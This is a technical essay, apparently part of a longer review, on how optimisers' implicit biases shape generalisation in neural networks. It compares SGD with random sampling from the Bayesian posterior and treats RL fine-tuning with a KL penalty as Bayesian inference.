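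The model f(x) = abx shows the effect. With one example, x = 1 and target 1, the loss is E = (ab − 1)²/2 and the modified loss is E × (1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)). Gradient flow preserves a² − b², while each discrete step multiplies it by 1 − h²(ab − 1)². When |ab − 1| = 1, a step of size h = 0.1 reduces this imbalance between the weights by 1%. A step of size 0.01 reduces it by 0.01%, but covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps, so the total reduction is about a tenth as large. Larger steps therefore lead to more balanced weights with a smaller a² + b². Step size does not change the learned function here, because ab = 1 at every minimum.

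The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the zero-loss solutions unchanged and alters only the path gradient descent takes to them. Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised the test accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that the penalty itself can help, apart from other effects of a large learning rate.

Implicit regularisation takes a different form in other optimisers. For SGD, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a penalty on each batch's gradient separately. For Adam, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds a term that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. This term typically hinders the reduction of that sum, but it can penalise the sum instead, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training.

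### Flat minima and the edge of stability

Barrett and Dherin expected the penalty to lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. A common measure is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The idea that flat minima generalise better dates back to the 1990s.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness can change without the function changing. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output the same. In the model f(x) = abx, with one example at x = 1, the sharpness at a minimum is the curvature a² + b² from the earlier example, and it differs between settings of a and b that give the same slope ab. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a function generalises.

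Rescaling can make any solution sharper, but it cannot make every solution flat. As in the weight-decay example, a² + b² is at least 2|w| for a slope of w. A limit on sharpness therefore excludes steep slopes, whichever pair of weights produces them.

The learning rate sets such a limit. In a direction with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9 and the weights settle, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1 and they oscillate more and more widely. The threshold is 2/η, which is 20 here. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with this learning rate can settle only at slopes of 10 or less.

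Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness typically rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss falls unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. The modified loss does not explain it because Barrett and Dherin's approximation requires sufficiently small steps, as *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes a possible mechanism from a 2026 paper by Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts. In this account, the directions of greatest curvature rotate during an instability, which steers the weights towards flatter regions.

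### Low norm against low sharpness

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) found in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (ICML 2026) that the preference for flat solutions conflicts with the preference for small weights. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from the same small initial weights at many learning rates. Below a critical learning rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as 2 divided by the learning rate, while the norm rose. The critical rate was about 2 divided by the greatest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on the same problem. The pattern recurred in convolutional networks, a residual network and a vision transformer.

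Their simplest model shows why the two preferences conflict. It predicts u1z1 + u2z2 for an input (z1, z2), where each coefficient is the square of a weight. Suppose that the true coefficients are both 1 and that the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 3. Three of the solutions that fit are:

| Solution | Coefficients (u1, u2) | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Mean squared error on new inputs |
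|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True function | (1, 1) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | (3, 0) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The new inputs here are independent standard normal numbers without noise. Keeping the weights small favours using the larger input component, which needs a smaller coefficient, while keeping sharpness low favours using the smaller component. A learning rate of 0.09 limits sharpness to about 22, which rules out the smallest-norm solution but still permits the true function.

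In the experiments with real networks, low learning rates never gave the lowest test error. In some settings, test error was lowest at an intermediate rate and rose at higher rates, but in others, including one with CIFAR-10, it did not rise. Matveev and colleagues also cite studies in which sharpness correlates weakly with test error, or in which sharper solutions generalise better. These results make flatness a poor candidate for a universal penalty. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, so they do not show how the noise in SGD affects the conflict.

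### Proofs that no single penalty is enough

The different margins show that a description of training has to include the optimiser. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon can start from the same random weights, and so with the same function prior P(f), but they still return different solutions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) links these differences to problems that occur when developers fine-tune a model with a different optimiser from the one used to pretrain it.

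Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, asked whether a fixed penalty can describe SGD on its own. They studied convex losses, which have no separate valleys and on which SGD provably generalises. For every penalty that meets some mild conditions, they constructed a problem where some other solution has a training loss at least as low as that of SGD's solution and a strictly lower penalty.

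The argument is easiest to follow for penalties that curve upwards in every direction, like the sum of squares. Suppose two weights start at (0, 0), and two losses are both zero at (0, 1) and along the line to its right. On one loss, with circular contours, gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1). On the other, with tilted contours, it drifts sideways and, with very small steps, ends at about (0.19, 1). Both points minimise both losses, so if training always chose the minimiser with the lowest penalty, their penalties would have to be equal. But the points between them also minimise both losses, and a penalty that curves upwards would be lower there, so no such penalty can explain both results.

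Dauber and colleagues then let the penalty depend on the distribution the examples come from, but not on the particular sample. Their construction has about as many weights as examples, and most examples affect weights that no other example does. Each of these examples pushes its weights towards one of two solutions that have the same loss on all the data. Two equally likely samples can therefore lead SGD to solutions that are far apart but fit both samples equally well, which no upward-curving penalty allows. For more general penalties, they proved that so many solutions can match SGD's loss and penalty that choosing among them arbitrarily would not guarantee generalisation.

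These are worst cases, and Dauber and colleagues accept that some form of implicit bias always exists. They show that a penalty cannot explain SGD's generalisation on every problem, which leaves open whether one can explain it for neural networks on natural data.

### Dependence on the data and their order

The posterior for a set of independent examples does not depend on their order, but the result of SGD can. Suppose SGD trains a linear classifier on the examples (1, 1) and (1, 0), both labelled +1, with a learning rate of 1 and weights that start at zero. The loss on each example is 1 minus its score, or zero once the score reaches 1. If (1, 1) comes first, the weights move to (1, 1). If (1, 0) comes first, they move to (1, 0). In either case both losses are then zero and training stops, but the two classifiers disagree on the input (−1, 2).

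Batch size can also change which margin an optimiser maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studied Adam with one example per step. On some constructed datasets, this version maximises the Euclidean margin, while full-batch Adam maximises the max-norm margin on the same data. More generally, in an approximation for Adam with a very long memory of past gradients, the training examples determine the norm that defines the margin. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximises the max-norm margin at every batch size.

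### How long networks remember their initial weights

If the result of training depends on the path taken, it may also depend on the starting point. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues, the accuracy of SGD with a low learning rate depended on the initial weight scale. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 left the gap of about 26 percentage points almost unchanged.

They propose that forgetting depends on accumulated regularisation instead of training time. For SGD without weight decay, this total is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size. For weight decay, it is the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates, and for Adam and similar optimisers it is the sum of the learning rates. With batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.01, a weight-decay total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and a total of 4.7 left a gap of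 less than 1 point.

The model f(x) = abx gives a reason for such a threshold. Under gradient flow with weight decay, the imbalance a² − b² is multiplied by e^(−2T), where T is the weight-decay total. About 15% of the imbalance remains at T = 0.94, and less than 0.01% at T = 4.7. For deep networks, Das and colleagues present these totals as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem.

They conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior that random weights create. Their experiment does not establish this, because it varied the initial weight scale, which should hardly affect P(f) in batch-normalised networks. A learner that followed P(f) would therefore perform about equally well at every scale, as the well-tuned SGD recipe with weight decay did. That recipe may have removed the effect of the initial scale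 while keeping the preferences that the architecture creates. Low-rate SGD departs more clearly from the prior.

### What an approximate prior can predict

A prior can still be a useful approximation. In the margin example, gradient descent returns one classifier after training on (2, 1) and another after training on (1, 2). If both training sets are equally common, each classifier appears half the time, as it would under a prior that gave them equal weight. Averaging over training sets can therefore hide violations of Bayes' rule that are obvious on each set. Mingard and colleagues' successful prediction for Boolean functions was also averaged over training sets, and it concerned the complexity of the solutions, not which function SGD would return.

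A prior can also depend on the data or the training recipe, as long as researchers fix the rule for choosing it before the run. Otherwise, they could put all the prior's weight on the function the trained network ended up with, and the prior would predict nothing. The critical learning rate of Matveev and colleagues meets this condition because it depends on the data but comes from gradient flow, not from the runs it describes. For P(f), researchers can meet it by measuring the prior or posterior through random sampling, then comparing the result with the functions that separate training runs return.

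## Does training find what random sampling would find?

The theorems about margins, rank and sharpness show that optimisers have their own bias towards certain solutions, but they don't show how much that bias matters in an ordinary neural network. The most direct way to find out is to draw random parameters until some of them fit the training data, then compare how well those networks generalise with how well networks trained by gradient descent do. If the two do equally well, the prior accounts for generalisation and the optimiser only has to fit the data.

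### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise mainly because solutions that generalise well occupy most of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data. This claim about geometry explains what trained networks do only if the optimiser also reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and either claim could be true without the other.

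Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong and a weak version of the claim that training finds what random sampling would find. In the strong version, training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of any parameter setting depends only on its prior density and its loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent distributes the weights differently from the posterior even inside a single quadratic bowl.

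Their weaker version applies only between basins. A basin is the whole region of parameter space from which training leads to the same low-loss region. Under this version, the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood around that region, but training may favour some parameter settings within the region over others.

Even the weaker version can fail. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 10. Gradient descent takes every start below 6 to region A and every other start to region B. If the settings that fit the data fill an interval of width 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, random sampling from those settings lands in A 25% of the time, while gradient descent ends there 60% of the time. The difference arises because sampling depends on how many settings in a region fit the data,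 while gradient descent depends on the size of the region's basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. The hypothesis is true only if regions with more fitting settings also tend to have larger basins, which only experiments can establish.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the hypothesis could also explain why adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD. If these optimisers approximate natural gradient descent, which in effect takes steps in function space instead of parameter space, they partly cancel the extra volume that the architecture gives to simple functions.

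Pakman and colleagues hold that good solutions occupy a large volume of parameter space because the prior favours simple functions, so they do not treat that volume as an explanation in its own right. Whether a solution generalises depends on inputs outside the training set, so no property of parameter space alone can give good solutions a large volume.

### Why guess-and-check samples the posterior exactly

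Let f be a function that fits the training set S. Guess-and-check, which stops at the first random draw that fits, returns f on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail to fit and draw k computes f. This has probability

(1 − P(S))^(k−1) × P(f)

Summing over all k gives P(f)/P(S), which is the posterior probability of f. The same argument works for parameter settings, and for a limit on the training loss in place of a perfect fit.

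The average number of draws is 1/P(S), or about 12 in the three-input example. It typically grows exponentially with the number of examples. If all labellings are equally probable, 16 examples with two classes take about 65,000 draws and 32 examples take 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 30 examples take 10^30. A prior that suits the data reduces these numbers, but not enough to make sampling practical for datasets of ordinary size. Researchers therefore either work with a few dozen examples or estimate the posterior another way.

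### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. Their main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd and identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which gives 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible functions. They trained the network on 10,000 images with SGD a million times, starting from different random weights and stopping each run after the first epoch that ended with no training errors. They then drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior.

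The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in both cases, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. By comparison, only about one in 8 × 10^24 of all possible labellings has three errors or fewer.

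The small mismatch is mostly in one direction. About 23,000 SGD runs returned functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, whereas only about 400 posterior samples were functions that SGD never returned. SGD found nearly all the functions that are likely under the posterior, along with some that are rare under it.

Mingard and colleagues saw similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and with a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate function more probable both under the posterior and in training with Adam. On a small set of radar measurements, the optimiser's mean error was 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for the posterior.

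Functions sampled using the neural tangent kernel theory of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The posterior matched SGD better than this idealised model of training did, even though the posterior does not model training.

The close agreement is still weaker evidence than the huge number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. Two learners that tend to misclassify the same few digits will produce largely the same functions most often, even if they work in very different ways.

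Mingard and colleagues' posterior also differs from what guess-and-check would return. They assumed infinite width. They also treated the labels as target outputs of 1 and −1, which made exact calculation possible, and then took the sign of each sampled output. Guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign, however small.

Requiring exact outputs instead of only correct labels can change predictions a lot. Suppose outputs have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs for a test image and a training image labelled 1 have correlation 0.9. If the training output only has to be positive, the test output is positive with probability 86%. If the training output has to equal 1, the probability is 98%. The mean error of 1.61% therefore does not measure how well guess-and-check would do on the same images. In other experiments, Mingard and colleagues used an approximation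 that requires only correct labels, but they applied it to functions that an optimiser had found or that they had constructed, not to a random sample from the posterior.

### Guess-and-check on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "volume hypothesis" in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* and sampled networks by literal guess-and-check. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fitted all the training images. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD to the same loss.

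Once a ReLU network labels every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number brings the loss close to zero without changing any label. Before comparing networks at the same loss, Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights in each layer to a standard size and recalculated the loss. They then compared only networks within the same narrow range of this normalised loss. In a talk on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that SGD would do much better without matching networks on normalised loss, because guess-and-check mostly returns networks with higher normalised losses.

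Much of the result depends on sorting the networks by normalised loss. A network has a low normalised loss if its outputs on the training images are large relative to its weights, which is a kind of wide margin. Gradient descent tends to find wide margins, so comparing networks at equal normalised loss removes much of the effect the optimiser might have.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison using average test accuracy, which does not depend on normalisation. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks from each method, the two methods first appeared to tie, at 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. They traced the tie to the initial weights. When SGD started from Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that makes the weights smaller in wider layers, it reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's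 accuracy hardly changed.

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network and produce large outputs. Once the labels are right, the loss is therefore tiny and training almost stops, even if some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. For example, when a correctly labelled image has a score of 20, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to that score is only two billionths of its maximum size. In a network with five layers and no biases, dividing every weight by 5 divides the score by 3,125 and raises the gradient to about half its maximum. This rescaling does not affect guess-and-check, because every label stays the same.

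In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, to about the level that SGD reaches from its usual start. This shows that SGD moves from typical solutions towards better ones that fill only a small part of the volume.

The prior still matters a great deal. Guessing between two digits gives an error of about 50%. Random networks that fit 16 images have an error of 17.2%, and SGD lowers this to 3.7%. By this measure, most of the improvement over guessing doesn't require an optimiser, but SGD removes nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors.

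SGD's advantage may not come entirely from a wide margin. After a single pass over the data, networks trained with SGD had normalised losses similar to those of guess-and-check networks, but were more accurate at equal normalised loss. Peleg and Hein used a different normalisation for this comparison, based on how steeply the output changes with the input.

The choice of normalisation also changes conclusions about network width. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the size of each weight matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A 100 × 100 matrix that passes every signal on unchanged has a size of 10, so the output is divided by 10 even though the matrix didn't amplify it. Wide networks therefore receive a larger correction than their behaviour justifies. Guess-and-check improved with width at a fixed value of this normalised loss, but became worse at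 a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's version.

### Typical networks with low training loss

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of regions that random draws would almost never hit, and their results have been more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used them to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume the entropy. The networks had 116 to 258 parameters and learned to separate 20 black points from 20 red ones on two intertwined spirals.

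Zhang then compared the test accuracy of networks trained by Adam with the volume-weighted average over all networks that have the same training loss. The average was higher in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points. For instance, training the smallest network for 2,000 passes gave a test accuracy of 71%, against an average of 83%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to four machine-learning tasks, again using small networks with weights kept within fixed limits. Pakman and colleagues report that, in many of the models, the typical network with low training loss generalised at least as well as one trained by highly optimised SGD. The version published in 2026 concludes that high-entropy networks generally outperform those found by SGD and similar methods, and that the advantage is larger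 in narrower networks. In one example, it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), offers a physical analogy for why training might do worse than sampling. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies as glass before its molecules can settle into their most favourable arrangement. Gradient descent may likewise lower the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that generalises poorly. The paper applies this idea to grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later.

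These results concern typical networks among those with low loss, rather than among all those that label the training data correctly, so they do not directly contradict Peleg and Hein. When weights are bounded, a network cannot reach a low loss just by scaling them up, so selecting for low loss selects for wide margins, much as the loss bins of Chiang and colleagues do. The networks are also small enough to be hard to optimise. Buzaglo and colleagues noted that training narrow networks often fails even when good weights exist, which fits with the advantage of random sampling fading as networks widen.

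### Estimating volumes with more training data

Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, whereas Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets relative to their networks. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used convolutional networks in which each weight is either 1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of parameter settings it contains.

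They estimated these counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that Zhang had also used. It sorts parameter settings into cells by how many training and test images they classify correctly, and keeps an estimate g of the number of settings in each cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and find the cell of the new setting.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or always if this ratio is above 1.
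3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor slightly above 1.

The walk therefore avoids cells it has visited often. Once the walk has visited all cells about equally, the algorithm reduces the factor and restarts the count of visits. The final estimates are proportional to the true number of settings in each cell. For example, if one cell contains 1,000 settings and another contains 10, the walk can visit both equally often only if the first has an estimate 100 times as large. The longest run took 645 hours.

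Almost all the weight settings that fit every training image have about the same test accuracy, so guess-and-check would almost certainly give that accuracy. The table compares it with the accuracy from full-batch gradient descent for the base model (about 76,000 weights) on MNIST with all ten digits.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Errors of sampling relative to gradient descent |
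|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 times |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 times |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 times |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally diminishes as data increase. They ran 12 comparisons, covering three architectures, two datasets, and training with and without random batches. The advantage shrank in all 12 when the number of images increased from 30 to 300. When it increased from 300 to 600, the advantage shrank in eight and grew in four. The four increases were between 0.6 and 4.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

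The conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage. Some narrowing of the gap in percentage points is expected as both methods approach 100% accuracy. As the last column shows, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the same model's ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Random sampling did not catch up with training in any of the 12 comparisons, and with 600 images it was still 5.4 to 13.5 points behind. The results do not show whether the gap would close with the tens of thousands of images in a normal training set. The networks also differ from ordinary ones because their weights are 1 or −1. The researchers had to train them with an algorithm designed for binary weights, so the comparison is not with ordinary SGD. On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent did better on average than training with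 random batches in all nine cases, so training's advantage over sampling doesn't depend on the noise in SGD.

More data can improve random sampling even if the prior strongly favours worse solutions. Suppose that functions with a 20% error rate have 10^12 times as much prior volume as functions with a 10% error rate. A function with a 20% error rate fits m random examples with probability 0.8^m, and one with a 10% error rate does so with probability 0.9^m. After 30 examples, the less accurate functions still have about 3 × 10^10 times as much of the remaining volume. The volumes are equal after about 235 examples, and after 600 the more accurate functions have 5 × 10^18 times as much.

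Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same tendency by measuring the volumes of minima under different amounts of training data. With little data, minima that generalise well exist, but they are sharp and have so little volume that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, they become large relative to other minima. Pakman and colleagues found a related effect in all their networks and datasets. As the training set grew, the range of test accuracies narrowed among networks that fit the training data.

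### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random sampling can be worse than gradient descent but can also work almost perfectly. They studied a form of matrix factorisation in which each measurement in the data is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown low-rank matrix. The learner's matrix is a product of d matrices, possibly with a nonlinear activation function between them. Here d is the depth, and the width k is the size of the inner matrices. The learner generalises well if its matrix also predicts measurements whose weights are perpendicular to those of the measurements it has seen.

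Their first theorem shows that as the width k grows with everything else fixed, the probability that guess-and-check generalises well approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers activation functions with φ(−x) = −φ(x), such as tanh or no activation, and most common distributions of the initial weights.

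As k grows, the entries of the product become independent normal variables with equal variance, by the same central-limit argument as for wide random networks. Weighted sums of such variables are independent when their weight vectors are perpendicular, so fitting the measurements gives no information about weighted sums perpendicular to the measured ones.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rank 1 and the learner sees three of its entries, all equal to 1. The fourth entry must then also be 1. A factorisation of width 1 can only produce matrices of rank at most 1, so guess-and-check finds roughly the right value. At infinite width, the fourth entry is normally distributed with mean 0, whatever the other three are.

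Gradient descent does not have this problem in the setting where both results apply. For products of two matrices without an activation function, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that gradient descent from very small random weights comes close to the true matrix, with a probability that approaches 1 as width grows. The theorem requires the measurements to nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, a condition called the restricted isometry property. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first formal proof of a case where guess-and-check generalises worse than gradient descent.

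The theorem does not imply that wide networks have useless priors in general. Each column of the product matrix corresponds to a network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are all perpendicular, and under the theorem's conditions on the activation function, a wide random network's outputs for perpendicular inputs are uncorrelated. But two photographs of the same digit share many bright pixels, so the prior correlates their outputs, and a label for one is evidence about the other. The Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues relies on such correlations.

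The second theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. As the depth d grows, the probability that guess-and-check fails to generalise falls in proportion to 1/d or faster. The proof uses the fact that a product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank 1. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If each factor stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as the next, the ratio is about 58 after ten factors and 600 million after 50. If the true matrix has rank 1, and the measurements distinguish low-rank matrices, a long product that fits the measurements must be close to the true matrix.

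This theorem has stricter assumptions, namely that there is no activation function, the true matrix has rank 1 and size 1, the weights are Gaussian, and the prior rescales every product to size 1. The architecture favours rank 1 solutions, which suits this target but could be a handicap for a target of higher rank.

In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess-and-check became worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict. The same pattern appeared with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the theorems do not cover. Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so neither gives the width or depth required in practice. The width theorem also fixes the maximum training loss in advance, so it does not rule out good generalisation at any given width if that maximum is small enough.

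### What could account for the disagreements

The results of the width and depth experiments do not follow a single pattern. The table shows how the accuracy of random sampling changes in each.

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | better at equal normalised loss | not compared here | 2–32 images, two classes |
| Peleg and Hein | about the same | worse | up to 32 images, two classes |
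| Zhang | worse | better | 40 points on two spirals |
| Pakman and colleagues | better in five of six cases | mixed | 30–600 images, binary weights |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse | better | matrix factorisation |

Depth helps if the functions it favours resemble the target, as in matrix factorisation, and can hurt if they do not. Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks were less likely to fit a small set of images, which means the labels had a lower marginal likelihood P(S) under the deeper prior. They expect depth would help random sampling with enough data, but guess-and-check is too slow to test this.

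The studies also differ in what they count as fitting the data, which may matter as much as the number of examples. Random sampling matched or beat training in classification experiments that required more than correct labels. Mingard and colleagues required outputs near 1 or −1, Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal normalised loss, and Yang and colleagues selected for low loss with limited weights. Gradient descent clearly beat random sampling in the experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues, which required only correct labels.

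Chiang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that this criterion matters. Among the networks they found by guess-and-check, those with lower normalised loss generalised better, although all of them labelled every training image correctly. A prior over functions defined only by their labels does not capture this difference. If a posterior conditioned on wide margins matches SGD, the likelihood includes part of the optimiser's bias, so the prior alone does not explain the match.

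Differences in training length also complicate the comparison. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs as soon as the training errors reached zero, which left little time for SGD to widen its margins, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes. But early stopping cannot fully explain the close match, because the function probabilities still agreed well with the posterior when Mingard and colleagues trained with the optimiser Adagrad for 64 passes after the last training error. The mean error in that experiment was 1.53%.

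None of these experiments measures the basins that the weaker volume hypothesis is about. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour. Comparing it with the volume of the low-loss region would show directly, rather than through average test accuracy, whether large regions also have large basins.

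## Fine-tuning with a pretrained model as the prior

The experiments that compare training with random sampling all begin with random weights. Developers of language models usually start from random weights only once, when they pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on much smaller datasets so that it answers questions or refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its prior is whatever bias toward some solutions over others pretraining produced.

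Bayes' rule allows this chaining because the posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next. The second prior is far more informative than the first. With the figures from the earlier prompt example (100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and three bits per token for ordinary text), a pretrained model makes a typical answer about 10^410 times as probable as a uniform prior does.

Real fine-tuning breaks the chain in one place. The developer keeps a single parameter setting from pretraining, not a distribution, and nothing in that setting records how far the weights ought to be free to move. The learning rate, the number of steps and any penalties decide that instead. It therefore helps to keep three priors apart:

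- A prior over parameter settings favours weights close to the pretrained ones. Stopping early has roughly this effect.
- A prior over behaviours covers the model's whole input-output function. It can make "gives bad advice about everything" more probable than "gives bad advice only about medicine".
- A prior over outputs is the probability that the pretrained model gives to each text that could follow a prompt.

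Researchers can read only the output prior directly from a model, and it does not determine the other two priors. In the model f(x) = abx, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs, but a small gradient step changes the slope about 50 times as much at the second setting. Two language models could likewise give the same outputs on every prompt and still change differently under the same fine-tuning.

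### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

There is an exact result for the output prior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training raises the average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone has a degenerate optimum, where the policy (the model's distribution over outputs) puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

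Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy π0. Training maximises

J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π‖π0)

where r(x) is the reward for text x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof of what the optimum is. Writing r(x) as β × ln e^(r(x)/β) combines the two terms into one:

J(π) = −β × average of ln[π(x) / (π0(x) × e^(r(x)/β))] under π

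Now let Z be the sum of π0(x) × e^(r(x)/β) over all texts, and define

π\*(x) = π0(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Then J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, which is the original policy times e^(r/β), renormalised. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

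Suppose an output has probability 1%, its reward is 2 higher than that of every alternative, and β = 0.5. Its weight relative to the alternatives grows by a factor of e^(2/0.5) = e^4, or 54.6, so its new probability is 0.546/(0.546 + 0.99), or about 36%. The table shows how the new probability depends on β and the starting probability.

| β | Output that starts at 1% | Output that starts at one in a million |
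|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the original model, so the optimum passes the test for exact Bayesian inference with a fixed prior. Forbidding some outputs, such as those with swear words, is ordinary conditioning. Drawing answers from the original model and discarding the forbidden ones gives samples from that posterior, which is guess-and-check with texts instead of parameters.

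Actual training departs from the formula in several ways. The network may be unable to represent π\*, and training stops after a limited number of steps. Training also reinforces only answers that the model generates. At β = 0.1, the formula raises an output from one in a million to 99.8%, but 100,000 sampled answers would include that output only about 10% of the time. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, that answer gets e^2 (about 7) times the weight it should have at β = 0.5.

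The penalty may matter less than the derivation suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view does not yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula partly explains this. If rewards under π0 are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this result compares optimal policies at different values of β, while the observed pattern is across successive points in a training run.

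The larger gap concerns prompts that do not occur in training. A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so rewarding its answers to medical questions can change its answers on any other topic. This would not happen if the policy were a table with a separate row for every prompt. How the network's other answers change depends on the prior over behaviours, for which there is no comparable formula.

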